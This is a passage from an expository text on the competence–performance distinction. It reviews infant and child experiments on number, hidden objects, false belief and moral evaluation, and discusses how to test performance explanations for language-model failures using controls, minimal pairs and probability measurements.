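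It is hard to say whether memory is extraneous to reasoning. Suppose a child hears that Ann is taller than Beth and that Beth is taller than Carol, and has to say whether Ann or Carol is taller. If she forgets one of the sentences, she will probably have to guess. Remembering sentences seems independent of reasoning, since she could recite both without seeing what follows from them. But to reach the conclusion, she has to combine the two facts in her mind. A tester can help her remember the sentences by repeating them, but he can't combine them for her without doing the reasoning himself. So "memory" includes both storage, which is an auxiliary factor, and combining facts, which looks like part of reasoning.

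Millière and Rathkopf also propose a causal criterion, which gives a different answer here. They call a demand auxiliary for a particular system if the failure comes from parts that do not contribute to the system's successes in normal circumstances. But the child's memory contributes every time she reasons successfully, so by this criterion forgetting would not be an auxiliary cause of failure. The criterion also seems to exclude the best-known example of a performance limit, the difficulty of understanding Chomsky's nested sentences, because listeners use memory to understand ordinary sentences too.

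Counting in analogies is another hard case. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. When models did badly on such puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, their defenders blamed the need to count positions. Counting is auxiliary if the question is whether a model can reason by analogy at all, since many analogies don't require it. But if the claim is that a model can solve letter puzzles in any alphabet, counting is part of the ability, because in this puzzle the solver has to find and apply the relation "two places along".

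Grzankowski and colleagues call a related difficulty the "specificity problem". People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs. But a chess computer may count as having beliefs under a definition loose enough to ignore all such details. Researchers have to decide which features of a human ability are essential and which merely accompany it, and they can't do this from scores alone. They can at least decide before the test, so that the result doesn't influence the definition.

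Limits on computation don't fit the two-part test, because Millière and Rathkopf define them as limits on the main task, not as a separate demand. Millière and Rathkopf treat success with more computation as evidence that the system already had the competence. Sometimes it is, as when a pupil finishes a sum correctly once she has paper. But someone can open a door by trying every key on a large bunch, and this doesn't show that he knew which key fitted. Success with more steps is evidence of competence only if the system uses the steps to carry out a method that is itself part of the competence.

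### Factors that hide a competence and factors that build it

The philosopher Rasmus Overmark argues in *Competence and performance revised* that some performance factors also shape how a competence develops. He calls these factors "diachronic", and calls a factor "synchronic" if it affects only how well a child can show a competence at a given time. His main example is pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and its role in learning to understand other people's minds.

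Psychologists often treat pragmatic difficulties as mere obstacles. For example, nativists, who think much of our understanding of minds is innate, used to argue that children fail false-belief tasks mainly because of demands such as having to hold back a tempting answer. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, accepts that this cannot explain why social and linguistic factors also affect the age at which children pass. He proposes that experience of conversations about beliefs changes how children interpret the task.

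Overmark argues that better pragmatic inference may also change what children learn. He uses the term "learning procedure" for the limits on attention and inference that govern how a child builds a competence. A child who starts to ask herself why people say what they say might notice more about their beliefs, and so learn more about beliefs in general. On this view, pragmatic inference can belong in an account of how children come to understand beliefs, even if it is conceptually independent of that understanding.

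Overmark thinks experiments can separate the two kinds of factor, and his definitions suggest how. If pragmatic difficulty only hides the competence, a clearer question should raise scores at once. If it also holds back development, children who practise pragmatic inference for several months should later do better than similar children who don't, even on tests that require very little such inference. Finding that children from more talkative families pass earlier would not settle this, because conversation could help children interpret the question, understand beliefs, or both.

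### Situation and culture

In *Cultural Differences and Inferences About Psychological Processes* (1971), the psychologists Michael Cole and Jerome Bruner objected to how their colleagues used the distinction between competence and performance. Many psychologists then held the "deficit hypothesis" that poor children, many of them from ethnic minorities, scored low on tests because deprived homes had damaged their language and thinking.

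Cole and Bruner recount how the linguist William Labov challenged this view. In a standard interview, an eight-year-old Black boy answered in single syllables, although the interviewer was also Black and from the neighbourhood. Later the same man visited the boy's home with one of the boy's friends, lay on the floor, brought out potato chips and began talking in dialect about taboo subjects. The boy joined in excitedly. Labov argued that asking all children the same question does not give them the same test, because they interpret it differently and have different reasons to answer. A child who expects to be insulted or harmed for speaking openly may sensibly say little.

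In another example, people estimated the number of cups of rice in a bowl. Kpelle rice farmers in Liberia who could not read were more accurate than Yale students, and their lead grew with the amount of rice. Educated people did better on many other measuring tasks. Cole and Bruner conclude that neither the farmers' better estimates of rice nor the students' better judgements of distance show a superior underlying competence.

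They accept much of Labov's criticism but warn against the opposite conclusion as well. One could always defend equal competence by claiming that some situation exists in which a group would do equally well. No list of failures could refute that claim, which makes it a version of the asymmetric rule. Even if such a situation does exist, the range of situations still matters. Labov's boy might talk brilliantly with friends and still be unable to use language for abstract plans outside a conversation. (Cole and Bruner raise this only as a possibility, and add that psychologists knew almost nothing about the situations that different groups meet from day to day.)

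They object that a competence defined apart from all situations and cultures leaves out much of what a psychologist needs to explain, which includes both a success at home and a failure in an interview. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, make a similar complaint about research on how people understand other minds. They argue that researchers have designed tasks to give that ability the most favourable conditions and have neglected how people actually use it. Performance explanations can still be used, but these objections give researchers reason to report the conditions under which a person or a model succeeds, and not just a verdict that the competence is present.

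### When a performance explanation is testable

Grzankowski and colleagues treat judging what a particular failure shows as an inference to the best explanation. Critics of language models often reason that a model with some general ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so a failure on one such task should make us doubt the model has it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this reasoning works only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability.

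Their example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem of perception. If a model can't tell which letters are in a token, it has to guess even if it can count, so the error is no evidence about counting. This explanation is unusually strong because anyone with the program that splits the text can check how it divides the word.

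They also compare some errors to human lapses. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother, repeating that answer even when the tester had changed the story to rule it out. Both errors may come from hastily matching the question to something familiar. An experimenter can confirm that people know whose Ark it was by asking them who built it. A tester who blames haste for a model's error needs the same kind of check, such as asking about the surgeon in a story that doesn't resemble the riddle.

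A performance explanation is therefore easiest to test when it meets three conditions:

- The researcher names the factor before seeing the results that it has to explain.
- She measures it separately from the failure.
- Removing it restores success in the target case but not in a control.

Naming the extraneous factor first stops a researcher from choosing a new obstacle after each failure. Measuring it separately shows whether it was present and whether she removed it. Katzir's instruction to think longer would have needed such a check. The control shows whether the change removed an obstacle or supplied the answer.

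Suppose the researcher suspects that children fail the question about Ann and Carol because they forget the sentences. She predicts this in advance and measures forgetting by asking them to recite what they heard. She then repeats the sentences until the children can recite them. In the control, she leaves out the sentence about Beth and Carol, so that nobody can work out the answer, but scores the children as if she had included it. The table shows three possible results, with invented scores before and after the repetition.

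| Explanation | Both sentences | Second sentence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting hid the reasoning | 55% → 85% | 50% → 50% |
| Children choose whoever they remember as "taller" | 55% → 85% | 50% → 85% |
| Forgetting did not cause the failures | 55% → 55% | 50% → 50% |

Without the control, the first two rows would look the same. In the second row, better memory helps only because the children recall that Ann was the taller one in her sentence and choose her without combining anything. A tester can use the same control with a language model by removing a necessary fact from a problem and then adding examples.

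Research on true-belief tasks comes close to meeting these conditions. According to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks*, earlier experiments had made the question less odd. One used no words, another warned the children that a "baby question" was coming, and a third added a character who was mistaken, so that asking about beliefs made sense. The children did much better each time. They also had no trouble with an equally trivial question that was not about anyone's mind, so triviality alone cannot explain the failures. The researchers suggest that trivial questions confuse children when they are also about beliefs. A separate measure of that confusion would strengthen the explanation.

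The strawberry explanation would be simple to test in the same way. The tester could first ask the model to spell the word, to check whether it has access to the letters. She could then put spaces between the letters, so that the model is likely to receive them one by one, and as a control add the same number of spaces elsewhere in the question. If only the spaces between the letters restore the correct count, hidden letters probably caused the error. If the model spells the word correctly and still miscounts, its defender needs another explanation and has to test that too.

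## Experiments with infants and children

Psychologists have often found that children fail a task until a certain age, and later found that much younger children pass a simpler one. Critics reply that the simpler task measures something else. The table lists four disputes of this kind, with approximate ages.

| Competence | Original task and age of success | Simpler test and age of reported success |
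|---|---|---|
| Knowing that spreading out a row leaves its number unchanged | Comparing two rows of counters: 6 or 7 years | Choosing a row of sweets: 2½ years |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Searching for a covered toy: 8 months, with errors until about 12 months | Looking longer at an impossible event: 3½ to 5 months |
| Understanding false beliefs | Predicting where a mistaken character will look: 4 years | Looking longer at an unexpected reach: 15 months |
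| Judging others by how they treat someone | Saying which child in a story was naughtier, and why: middle childhood | Reaching for a helpful puppet: 6 months |

### How looking-time tests work

Until the 1980s, psychologists mostly studied what infants know about objects by watching them reach and search. After that, they increasingly measured how long infants looked at events, as in the experiments with floating objects described earlier. *Psychological and Sociomoral Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and colleagues, 2015) singles out one such method, violation of expectation, as particularly helpful. Experimenters show infants one event that fits an expectation and another that violates it. If the infants look longer at the violation, the experimenters infer that the infants had the expectation.

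In Amanda Woodward's experiments of the late 1990s, infants aged five to nine months watched a hand reach past a ball and grasp a teddy bear. Woodward repeated the event six to fourteen times, until the infants' looking time fell to a level she had set in advance. She then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event the hand reached to the new place for the bear, and in the other it reached to the old place for the ball. The infants looked longer when it grasped the ball.

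The swap rules out the explanation that the infants were reacting only to a new movement. If they had been, they should have looked longer at the reach for the bear, because that hand took the new path. Woodward concluded that they had understood the reach as aimed at a particular toy, but later experiments changed this interpretation. When the bear was the only toy present during the repetitions, infants looked about equally at the two test events. Baillargeon and colleagues infer that infants in the original version had attributed a preference to the person, which they could do only after seeing her choose one toy over another.

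An experimenter has to rule out simpler differences between the two events and predict in advance which one infants will look at longer. Infants often prefer something new, but they may prefer something familiar if they have not finished taking it in. Without a prediction, the experimenter could count longer looking at either event as success.

A different method, anticipatory looking, records where a child looks before an event happens. If a person is about to open one of two doors, a child who knows what the person wants may look at the correct door before it opens. But some children wait for the door to open before looking, and their looks then provide no evidence of what they know.

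### What a group of eight or twelve infants can show

Infants cry, fall asleep and lose interest, and laboratories have to find families willing to bring them in, so many well-known results come from groups of eight to sixteen infants. Suppose researchers offer infants two puppets, expect them to prefer one, and accept the result only if a preference that strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. At least seven infants in a group of eight must then choose the expected puppet, or at least ten in a group of twelve.

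Suppose that 65% of all infants prefer that puppet. A study of eight infants would detect the preference with a probability of only 0.17, and a study of twelve with a probability of 0.15, so about five in six studies of these sizes would miss it. A study of 100 infants would detect it with a probability of 0.91.

When groups are small, a larger share of the positive results are false, because small groups produce so few true positives. Small groups do not in themselves raise the rate of false positives, which is 3.5% for seven out of eight. If real preferences exist in 30% of the cases researchers investigate, a third of the positive results from groups of eight would be false, compared with a tenth from groups of 100.

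Excluding a single infant can also change the result of a small study. Suppose a laboratory tests nine infants and seven choose the expected puppet. If the experimenter then excludes one of the other two as too fussy, the result becomes seven out of eight. A laboratory that always allowed itself one such exclusion would get a false positive 9% of the time. To avoid this, researchers can set the exclusion rules beforehand and have someone apply them without knowing what the infant chose.

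A successful small study will also exaggerate a modest effect. If the true preference is 65%, a group of eight can pass only if it shows a preference of at least 88%. Another laboratory that repeats the study will probably find a weaker preference, or none, even though the effect is real.

### Number and the rows of sweets

In Piaget's test of number conservation, an experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters. Once the child agrees that the rows have the same number, the experimenter spreads one row out. Four-year-olds usually say that the longer row now has more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand that number stays the same when only the arrangement changes.

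Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever suspected that the task underestimated what children knew. Bever (1982) recalls in *Regressions in Mental Development* that they thought children might not care about rows of clay balls, and might be confused by the word "same", which can refer to the same objects as well as the same number. So they used sweets, asked about "more" instead of "same", and let the children eat the row they chose.

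Four-year-olds did only slightly better with sweets than with clay balls, and they still tended to choose the longer row, which had fewer sweets. Two-year-olds, who were also tested, chose correctly almost every time with both sweets and clay. Mehler and Bever feared that their assistant had influenced the children. They had her run a new experiment without telling her the first results, and found the same pattern.

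Mehler and Bever published the finding in 1967. They proposed that two-year-olds have an innate ability to compare the rows, and that by four a new rule of thumb overrides it, that whatever looks bigger has more. Children succeed again at about six, when they have mastered whole numbers. This is a performance explanation of the four-year-olds' failure, but not the one Mehler and Bever had set out to test.

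Piaget replied in 1968 that Mehler and Bever had not tested conservation. In the version Mehler describes, the experimenter started with equal rows, added two sweets to one and squeezed that row together. A child could choose correctly by comparing the final rows, without knowing that rearranging a row doesn't change how many sweets are in it. Mehler later accepted much of this point, writing in his chapter of Bever's book that it no longer seems warranted to call the children's behaviour "conservationlike".

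Harry Beilin raised a different objection, that two-year-olds might have chosen the row with the added sweets only because the experimenter had touched it last. Mehler tested this with two containers. After the child and experimenter agreed that each held ten sweets, the experimenter poured one lot into a tall beaker and the other into a dish. In some trials the amounts stayed equal, and in others the experimenter added a sweet to one container after pouring.

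| Age | Equal amounts: chose the taller container | One sweet added: chose the container with more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years to 2 years 7 months | 23 of 40 (58%) | 60 of 83 (72%) |
| 2 years 8 months to 3 years 3 months | 31 of 44 (70%) | 51 of 79 (65%) |
| 3 years 4 months to 3 years 11 months | 32 of 42 (76%) | 42 of 74 (57%) |

As they got older, the children chose the taller container more often and the fuller one less often. In another experiment, the researcher removed a sweet instead of adding one, so choosing the container touched last would be wrong. Even so, 69% of the youngest children chose correctly. When the dish held more, 21 of 32 in this group chose it, compared with 6 of 16 children aged about three and a half.

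These results count against Beilin's explanation, but they are much weaker than the near-perfect scores with rows. If 45% of the youngest children knew which container held more and the rest guessed, about 72% would choose correctly. Mehler reports somewhat different results when the experimenter tipped the sweet out of the container instead of lifting it with a spatula. If two-year-olds were responding only to the number of sweets, the method of removal should not have mattered.

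Attempts to replicate the original finding had mixed results. Bever writes that it became "an accepted scientific fact", but Mehler acknowledges in the same book that some investigators failed to reproduce it. He suggests that they may have relied too much on speech. He may be right, but to support this explanation, someone would have to compare scores on versions of the test with more and less speech.

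In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that Piaget's task also misled children because an adult who deliberately rearranges a row of counters and then repeats her question seems to expect a new answer. They had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row instead. Of 80 children aged about four to six, 50 said that the number of counters was unchanged, compared with 13 when the adult moved them.

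Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this explanation in 1986 by having the teddy add or remove a counter. If the teddy helped only by making the question less misleading, children should have noticed that the number had changed. Many said that nothing had changed, so the teddy had probably distracted some of them from the row altogether, which would make at least part of the improvement a false positive.

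The evidence for an early understanding of very small numbers is better. In 1972 Rochel Gelman taught children from the age of three that a plate with three toy mice was the "winner" and a plate with two was the "loser". She then secretly altered the winning plate. If a mouse was missing, the children were surprised and often looked for it, but if she had only moved the mice closer together or further apart, they generally still called it the winner. So by three, children can treat the length of a row as irrelevant when it contains two or three things. Mehler and Bever showed that two-year-olds can often choose the larger amount, but this does not show that they understand conservation in Piaget's sense.

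### Objects out of sight

Piaget noticed that infants younger than about eight months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just watched someone cover. Slightly older infants will search, but they make the A-not-B error. After finding a toy several times at one place, A, they watch the experimenter hide it at another, B, and then reach for A again. Piaget thought these infants did not yet conceive of objects as existing independently of their own actions.

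But to lift the cloth, an infant has to plan one action to carry out another. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman removed this demand. They let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. They then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped where it would touch it. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. Two years later, Baillargeon found the same result in infants of four and a half months, and in some of only three and a half months.

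Nativists regard such results as signs of innate knowledge. Baillargeon and colleagues describe one proposal, that infants are born with a system for reasoning about objects. The system leads them to expect that objects persist and do not spontaneously vanish, pass through one another, break apart or change their appearance. Infants then learn the details from experience. On an empiricist reading, infants have to learn most of this, and some of the early successes reflect simpler responses to what they see.

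Infants in the drawbridge experiment may have been responding to movement or familiarity rather than impossibility. The impossible event contained more movement than the possible one, and it repeated the full swing that the infants had already seen. When Baillargeon moved the box out of the way as a control, infants showed no preference for the full swing. But in 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer found that infants looked longer at the full swing even when it was possible. Because these results conflict, the drawbridge experiment alone is weak evidence that infants know about hidden objects, and the case for such knowledge now depends more on other looking-time experiments.

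Marshall Haith raised a more general objection in 1998. An infant who has just seen a box may keep a fading trace of it for a few seconds. A scene that conflicts with the trace could hold her attention even if she did not know that the box was still there. He wanted researchers to rule out such sensory explanations before crediting infants with beliefs or reasoning.

Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that knowledge of hidden objects comes in degrees. A weak representation of a toy may be enough to affect how long an infant looks, while reaching for the toy requires a stronger one. Each time infants see hidden things reappear, the representation strengthens. On this account, there is no single age at which infants acquire the competence, because different tasks require different strengths.

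One experiment tested the claim that young infants fail to retrieve hidden objects only because they cannot plan the necessary actions. The researchers taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel or press a button to get a distant toy, then put a screen in front of the toy. The infants retrieved it more often when the screen was transparent than when it was opaque, although the action was the same. Difficulty with the action therefore cannot explain the whole failure. A nativist could still reply that remembering the toy and acting at the same time is too demanding, so the result does not settle whether infants know that the hidden toy still exists.

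Infants also reach for objects in the dark. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object on one side, held their hands still, and switched off the lights. Once their hands were released, the infants reached more often towards the side where they had seen the object. Reaching, as well as looking, can therefore reveal memory for an unseen object. But the result also fits the graded account, because in a dark room nothing visible competes with the memory.

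There is good evidence that memory is part of the problem in the A-not-B error. Adele Diamond tested 25 infants every two weeks and varied the time between hiding the toy and letting them reach for it. At seven and a half months, a delay of less than two seconds caused errors. The delay needed to cause errors increased by about two seconds a month, to more than ten seconds at twelve months. With shorter delays the same infants usually searched in the right place, so they could not have believed that the toy always returned to A.

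Some infants reach for A even when they can see the toy through a transparent cover at B, so forgetting does not fully explain the error. Diamond argued that infants also have difficulty suppressing a reach that has worked before. Researchers have identified demands that the task makes on infants, who have often succeeded when researchers reduced those demands.

The results that nativists find hardest to explain come from much older children. In 2000 Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors. Behind one of the doors, the ball was stopped by a solid wall whose top was visible above the screen. Two-year-olds opened the doors more or less at random, whereas most three-year-olds found the ball. Yet looking-time experiments had suggested that infants of a few months expect a solid barrier to stop a ball.

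Two-year-olds can open doors and they want the ball, so neither poor hand control nor lack of interest explains their failure to find it. Perhaps they can recognise a wrong outcome but cannot predict the right one. Whether they "know" that walls stop balls depends on what we count as knowledge. Infants clearly retain some information about hidden objects, which Piaget's search tasks had missed. It is unsettled whether the information that makes infants look longer is an early form of the knowledge that guides a three-year-old's search.

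### False beliefs

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. When asked where Maxi will look, most children under four point to the cupboard where the chocolate really is. Most older children realise that he still thinks it is where he left it.

Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julia Watson combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks in a meta-analysis published in 2001. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about three years and eight months and kept improving after that. Children who guessed between two places would also get about half right. The youngest children did much worse than that because they consistently chose the object's real location.

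The meta-analysis also examined whether easier versions of the task helped younger children more. We would expect this if they already understood false beliefs but the demands of the task were hiding it. Flavell and Wohlwill's formula, described earlier, shows why. In the invented figures below, competence is the probability that a child understands false beliefs, and k is how well she copes with demands. The task term is 0.25 for the harder version and 0.81 for the easier one.

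| Explanation | Age | Competence | k | Harder version | Easier version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early competence, hidden by demands | Three | 0.9 | 0 | 23% | 73% | 50 points |
| | Five | 0.9 | 0.8 | 68% | 86% | 18 points |
| Competence develops between three and five | Three | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| | Five | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 72% | 32 points |

Wellman and his colleagues found that several changes to the task helped, such as presenting the move as a trick on the character. But these changes mostly helped younger and older children by similar amounts, and did not raise the youngest clearly above chance. They concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes between about three and five.

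Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie replied that an innate concept of belief could produce the same results. To answer correctly, a child also has to resist answering with the object's real location, and this skill may develop gradually. Easier tasks could then help children of all ages. The meta-analysis therefore counts against the claim that three-year-olds fail only because the standard question is needlessly hard, but it does not rule out every form of early competence.

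In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants understand false beliefs without asking them any questions. Their 56 infants, all about 15 months old, watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some conditions the toy then changed places while she could not see it. She then reached into one of the boxes. When she had a false belief about where the toy was, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box that actually held it, as though they expected her to act on what she believed. Each of the eight groups in the study had only seven infants.

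Cecilia Heyes offered a simpler explanation in 2014. Infants may remember a scene as a pattern of colours, shapes and movements, and look longer when the woman's reach matches that pattern less well. A surprising event, such as a toy that moves by itself, may also disrupt their memory of what came before. The condition that gives the woman a false belief also contains different movements, so infants could react differently to it without considering her beliefs. Rose Scott and Baillargeon replied that infants had succeeded in experiments with many different designs, and that Heyes would need new assumptions to explain each one.

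A 2011 experiment by Atsushi Senju and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty. They gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold to try, and gave others one that looked the same but that they could see through. All the infants then watched the same film, in which a person wore such a blindfold while a toy was moved away. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked in advance to where the person would falsely believe the toy was. Since both groups saw the same film, its colours and movements cannot explain the difference between them.

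The result depends on anticipatory looking, however, and later studies have cast doubt on that method. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first to where a person with a false belief would search. Several other laboratories could not reproduce this. Hernik, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original authors, then tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original films and procedure. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), they conclude that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions at all, and so cannot measure whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

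They add that their results do not show whether infants have this understanding. If a child does not predict what anyone will do, the test cannot show what she expects a mistaken person to do. But the original result is no longer evidence of early competence.

A much larger collaboration started with a simpler distinction, between a person who knows something and one who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' anticipatory looks differed clearly between the two conditions, but the toddlers' did not differ as predicted. This failure is more informative than the earlier one because pilot studies had shown that the method could get toddlers of this age to predict simple actions. Toddlers in those studies looked ahead to where someone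 pursuing a goal would go.

Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or could not show it. The extra step of tracking what someone has seen may have been too much for them. The researchers have not yet used this method to test false beliefs on the same scale. They had their plan reviewed and accepted before they had the results, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished.

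In another task, toddlers did show some sensitivity to knowledge. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports an eye-tracking study of 199 children aged 27 months and 131 aged 36 months. Even the younger group distinguished "know" from "think" and favoured the speaker who expressed certainty. They may have some grasp of what knowing is, or may have learned only that people who say "I know" tend to be right.

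Many older children who have begun to pass false-belief tasks fail true-belief ones, but the experiments described earlier suggest that they fail because the question is misleadingly trivial. There is therefore strong evidence that most children understand false beliefs by the age of four or five. The evidence that infants understand them has weakened because some of the best-known results have failed to replicate, but those failures do not show that infants lack the competence.

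### Helpers and hinderers

Piaget's work also suggested that children develop late the ability to judge people by their intentions. He told them about a boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups and another who broke one while trying to steal some jam. Younger children often said the boy who broke more cups was naughtier. To answer, they had to follow two stories, remember them and explain a judgement in words.

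In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported a test for infants who could not yet speak. The infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. When the experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no preference when the shape on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself.

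A further experiment added a neutral shape that neither helped nor hindered, with only eight infants in each group. At both ages, seven of eight infants chose the helper over the neutral shape, and seven of eight chose the neutral shape over the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues suggested that evaluating others by their actions may be an early, unlearned basis for moral thought.

Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so infants saw something lively whenever the helper appeared. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. When it bounced in both cases, they had no clear preference. The researchers concluded that infants chose whichever shape they associated with the bouncing, without needing any concept of helping.

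Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's climber had not seemed to want to reach the top. In her films the climber's eyes were fixed on the summit, while in his they could roll in any direction. She removed the bouncing and varied the eyes. Infants preferred the helper when the climber gazed uphill, but not when its eyes moved freely. This is a well-constructed performance explanation because it identifies a feature that should matter only if infants are interpreting the climber's goal, and tests that feature separately. The result also shows that infants can prefer the helper without the bouncing. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that about two in three infants chose the helpful character across many such experiments.

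The largest test so far found no preference. In 2024 Kelsey Lucca and a collaboration of 37 laboratories, in which Hamlin took part, reported a hill experiment planned in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and could include 567 of them in the analysis. Among infants who saw a climber with eyes, 49.3% chose the helper, and among those who saw an object without eyes, 55.9% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

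About 300 infants saw the climber with eyes, judging by the percentages. For a group of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 55%. That range is consistent with a slight preference for helpers, but not with the two-in-three preference in the meta-analysis, at least under these conditions.

A small sample alone doesn't explain the original result either. If infants had no preference, at least 26 of 28 would choose the helper by chance in fewer than two out of a million experiments. Even if 65% of all infants preferred helpers, a result this strong would occur in only about one experiment in 1,400. Something about the original experiment probably made its infants choose so consistently. It may have been the climber's apparent goal, the bouncing or a detail nobody has identified.

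A defender of early competence can point out that the 37 laboratories showed recorded events, while Hamlin and her colleagues had used live puppets. Many infants find it harder to learn from a screen. A laboratory could test whether this mattered by showing half of a large group the live version and the other half a recording, with the same rules for excluding infants. Until someone does, the use of recordings is only a possible explanation for the 37 laboratories' result.

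Experiments with other scenes raise a similar question about what infants respond to. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, Woo (2023) notes that in some of these scenes the helper also interacts more with the character who needs help. Adults tend to like people who imitate others, move in time with them or show positive emotion, and infants are sensitive to these behaviors too. Infants might therefore choose the more sociable character without considering whether it helped anyone reach a goal. Woo concludes that infants and toddlers do take goals into account. That may be true even though the hill experiment, which made the idea famous, is no longer good evidence for it.

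## Reading a model's probabilities and internal states instead of its answers

Comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" may show that it distinguishes them, even if it answers wrongly when asked which is better English.

Sentence probabilities are tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. A log probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. The figures below are invented.

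| | Every | child | has / have | studied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −7.0 | −19.5 |
| Every child have studied | −6.0 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −7.2 | −23.7 |

The totals differ by 4.2, which makes the grammatical sentence about 67 times as probable as the other (e^4.2 ≈ 67).

The same model may still do badly when the tester asks it which sentence is grammatical. Suppose she numbers the sentences and asks for "1" or "2" as the answer. With the grammatical sentence first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.55 and "2" 0.40. When she swaps the sentences, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.43. The model favours "1" both times, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

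A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Researchers need these pairs because the probability of a single sentence doesn't measure its acceptability unless they normalise it somehow, as *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) explains. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Within a minimal pair, length and vocabulary are nearly the same. The most widely used English collection is *BLiMP*, for which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates written by linguists. People's combined judgements agreed with the intended answers 96.4% of the time.

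### Asking compared with measuring

Hu and Levy compared the two methods in six models, three from the Flan-T5 family (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their simplest task was to predict the last word of a sentence such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". They measured the probability of "wings" straight after "large", and again after asking the model which word was most likely to come next. The first figure is the model's prediction by definition, so the second would match it if the model reported its own predictions perfectly, but the two figures differed.

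In a second task, the models had to choose between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two tasks tested grammar, with prompts that presented either one or both sentences of a pair. Every model that scored above chance did better when it had both sentences to compare.

Direct measurement generally did better, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 model, for example, predicted words best after an instruction. On the whole, the further a task and its wording departed from plain word prediction, the less the prompted results agreed with the direct ones, as we would expect if the question itself were an obstacle. Hu and Levy tried only three styles of prompt and gave no worked examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference.

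The direct method also requires access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI didn't provide them for its chat models, so Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4, which many of the critics had tested.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether individual sentences were grammatical. The models scored close to chance, and their answers were unstable and biased towards "yes". The researchers took this as evidence that the models had poor linguistic ability.

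A tendency to say "yes" can lower a model's score even when the model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that accepts 95% of the grammatical sentences and 75% of the ungrammatical ones is only 60% accurate, though it accepts grammatical sentences more often. A model that accepted every sentence would score 50% and show no sensitivity to the difference. Comparing sentences in pairs, one grammatical and one not, removes the bias because "yes" is no longer a possible answer.

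In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by turning the same materials into minimal pairs and comparing probabilities. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models now scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on most constructions. The exception was nested clauses like those in the sentence about the nurse, on which people also did little better than chance. The size of the probability difference also strongly predicted people's judgements.

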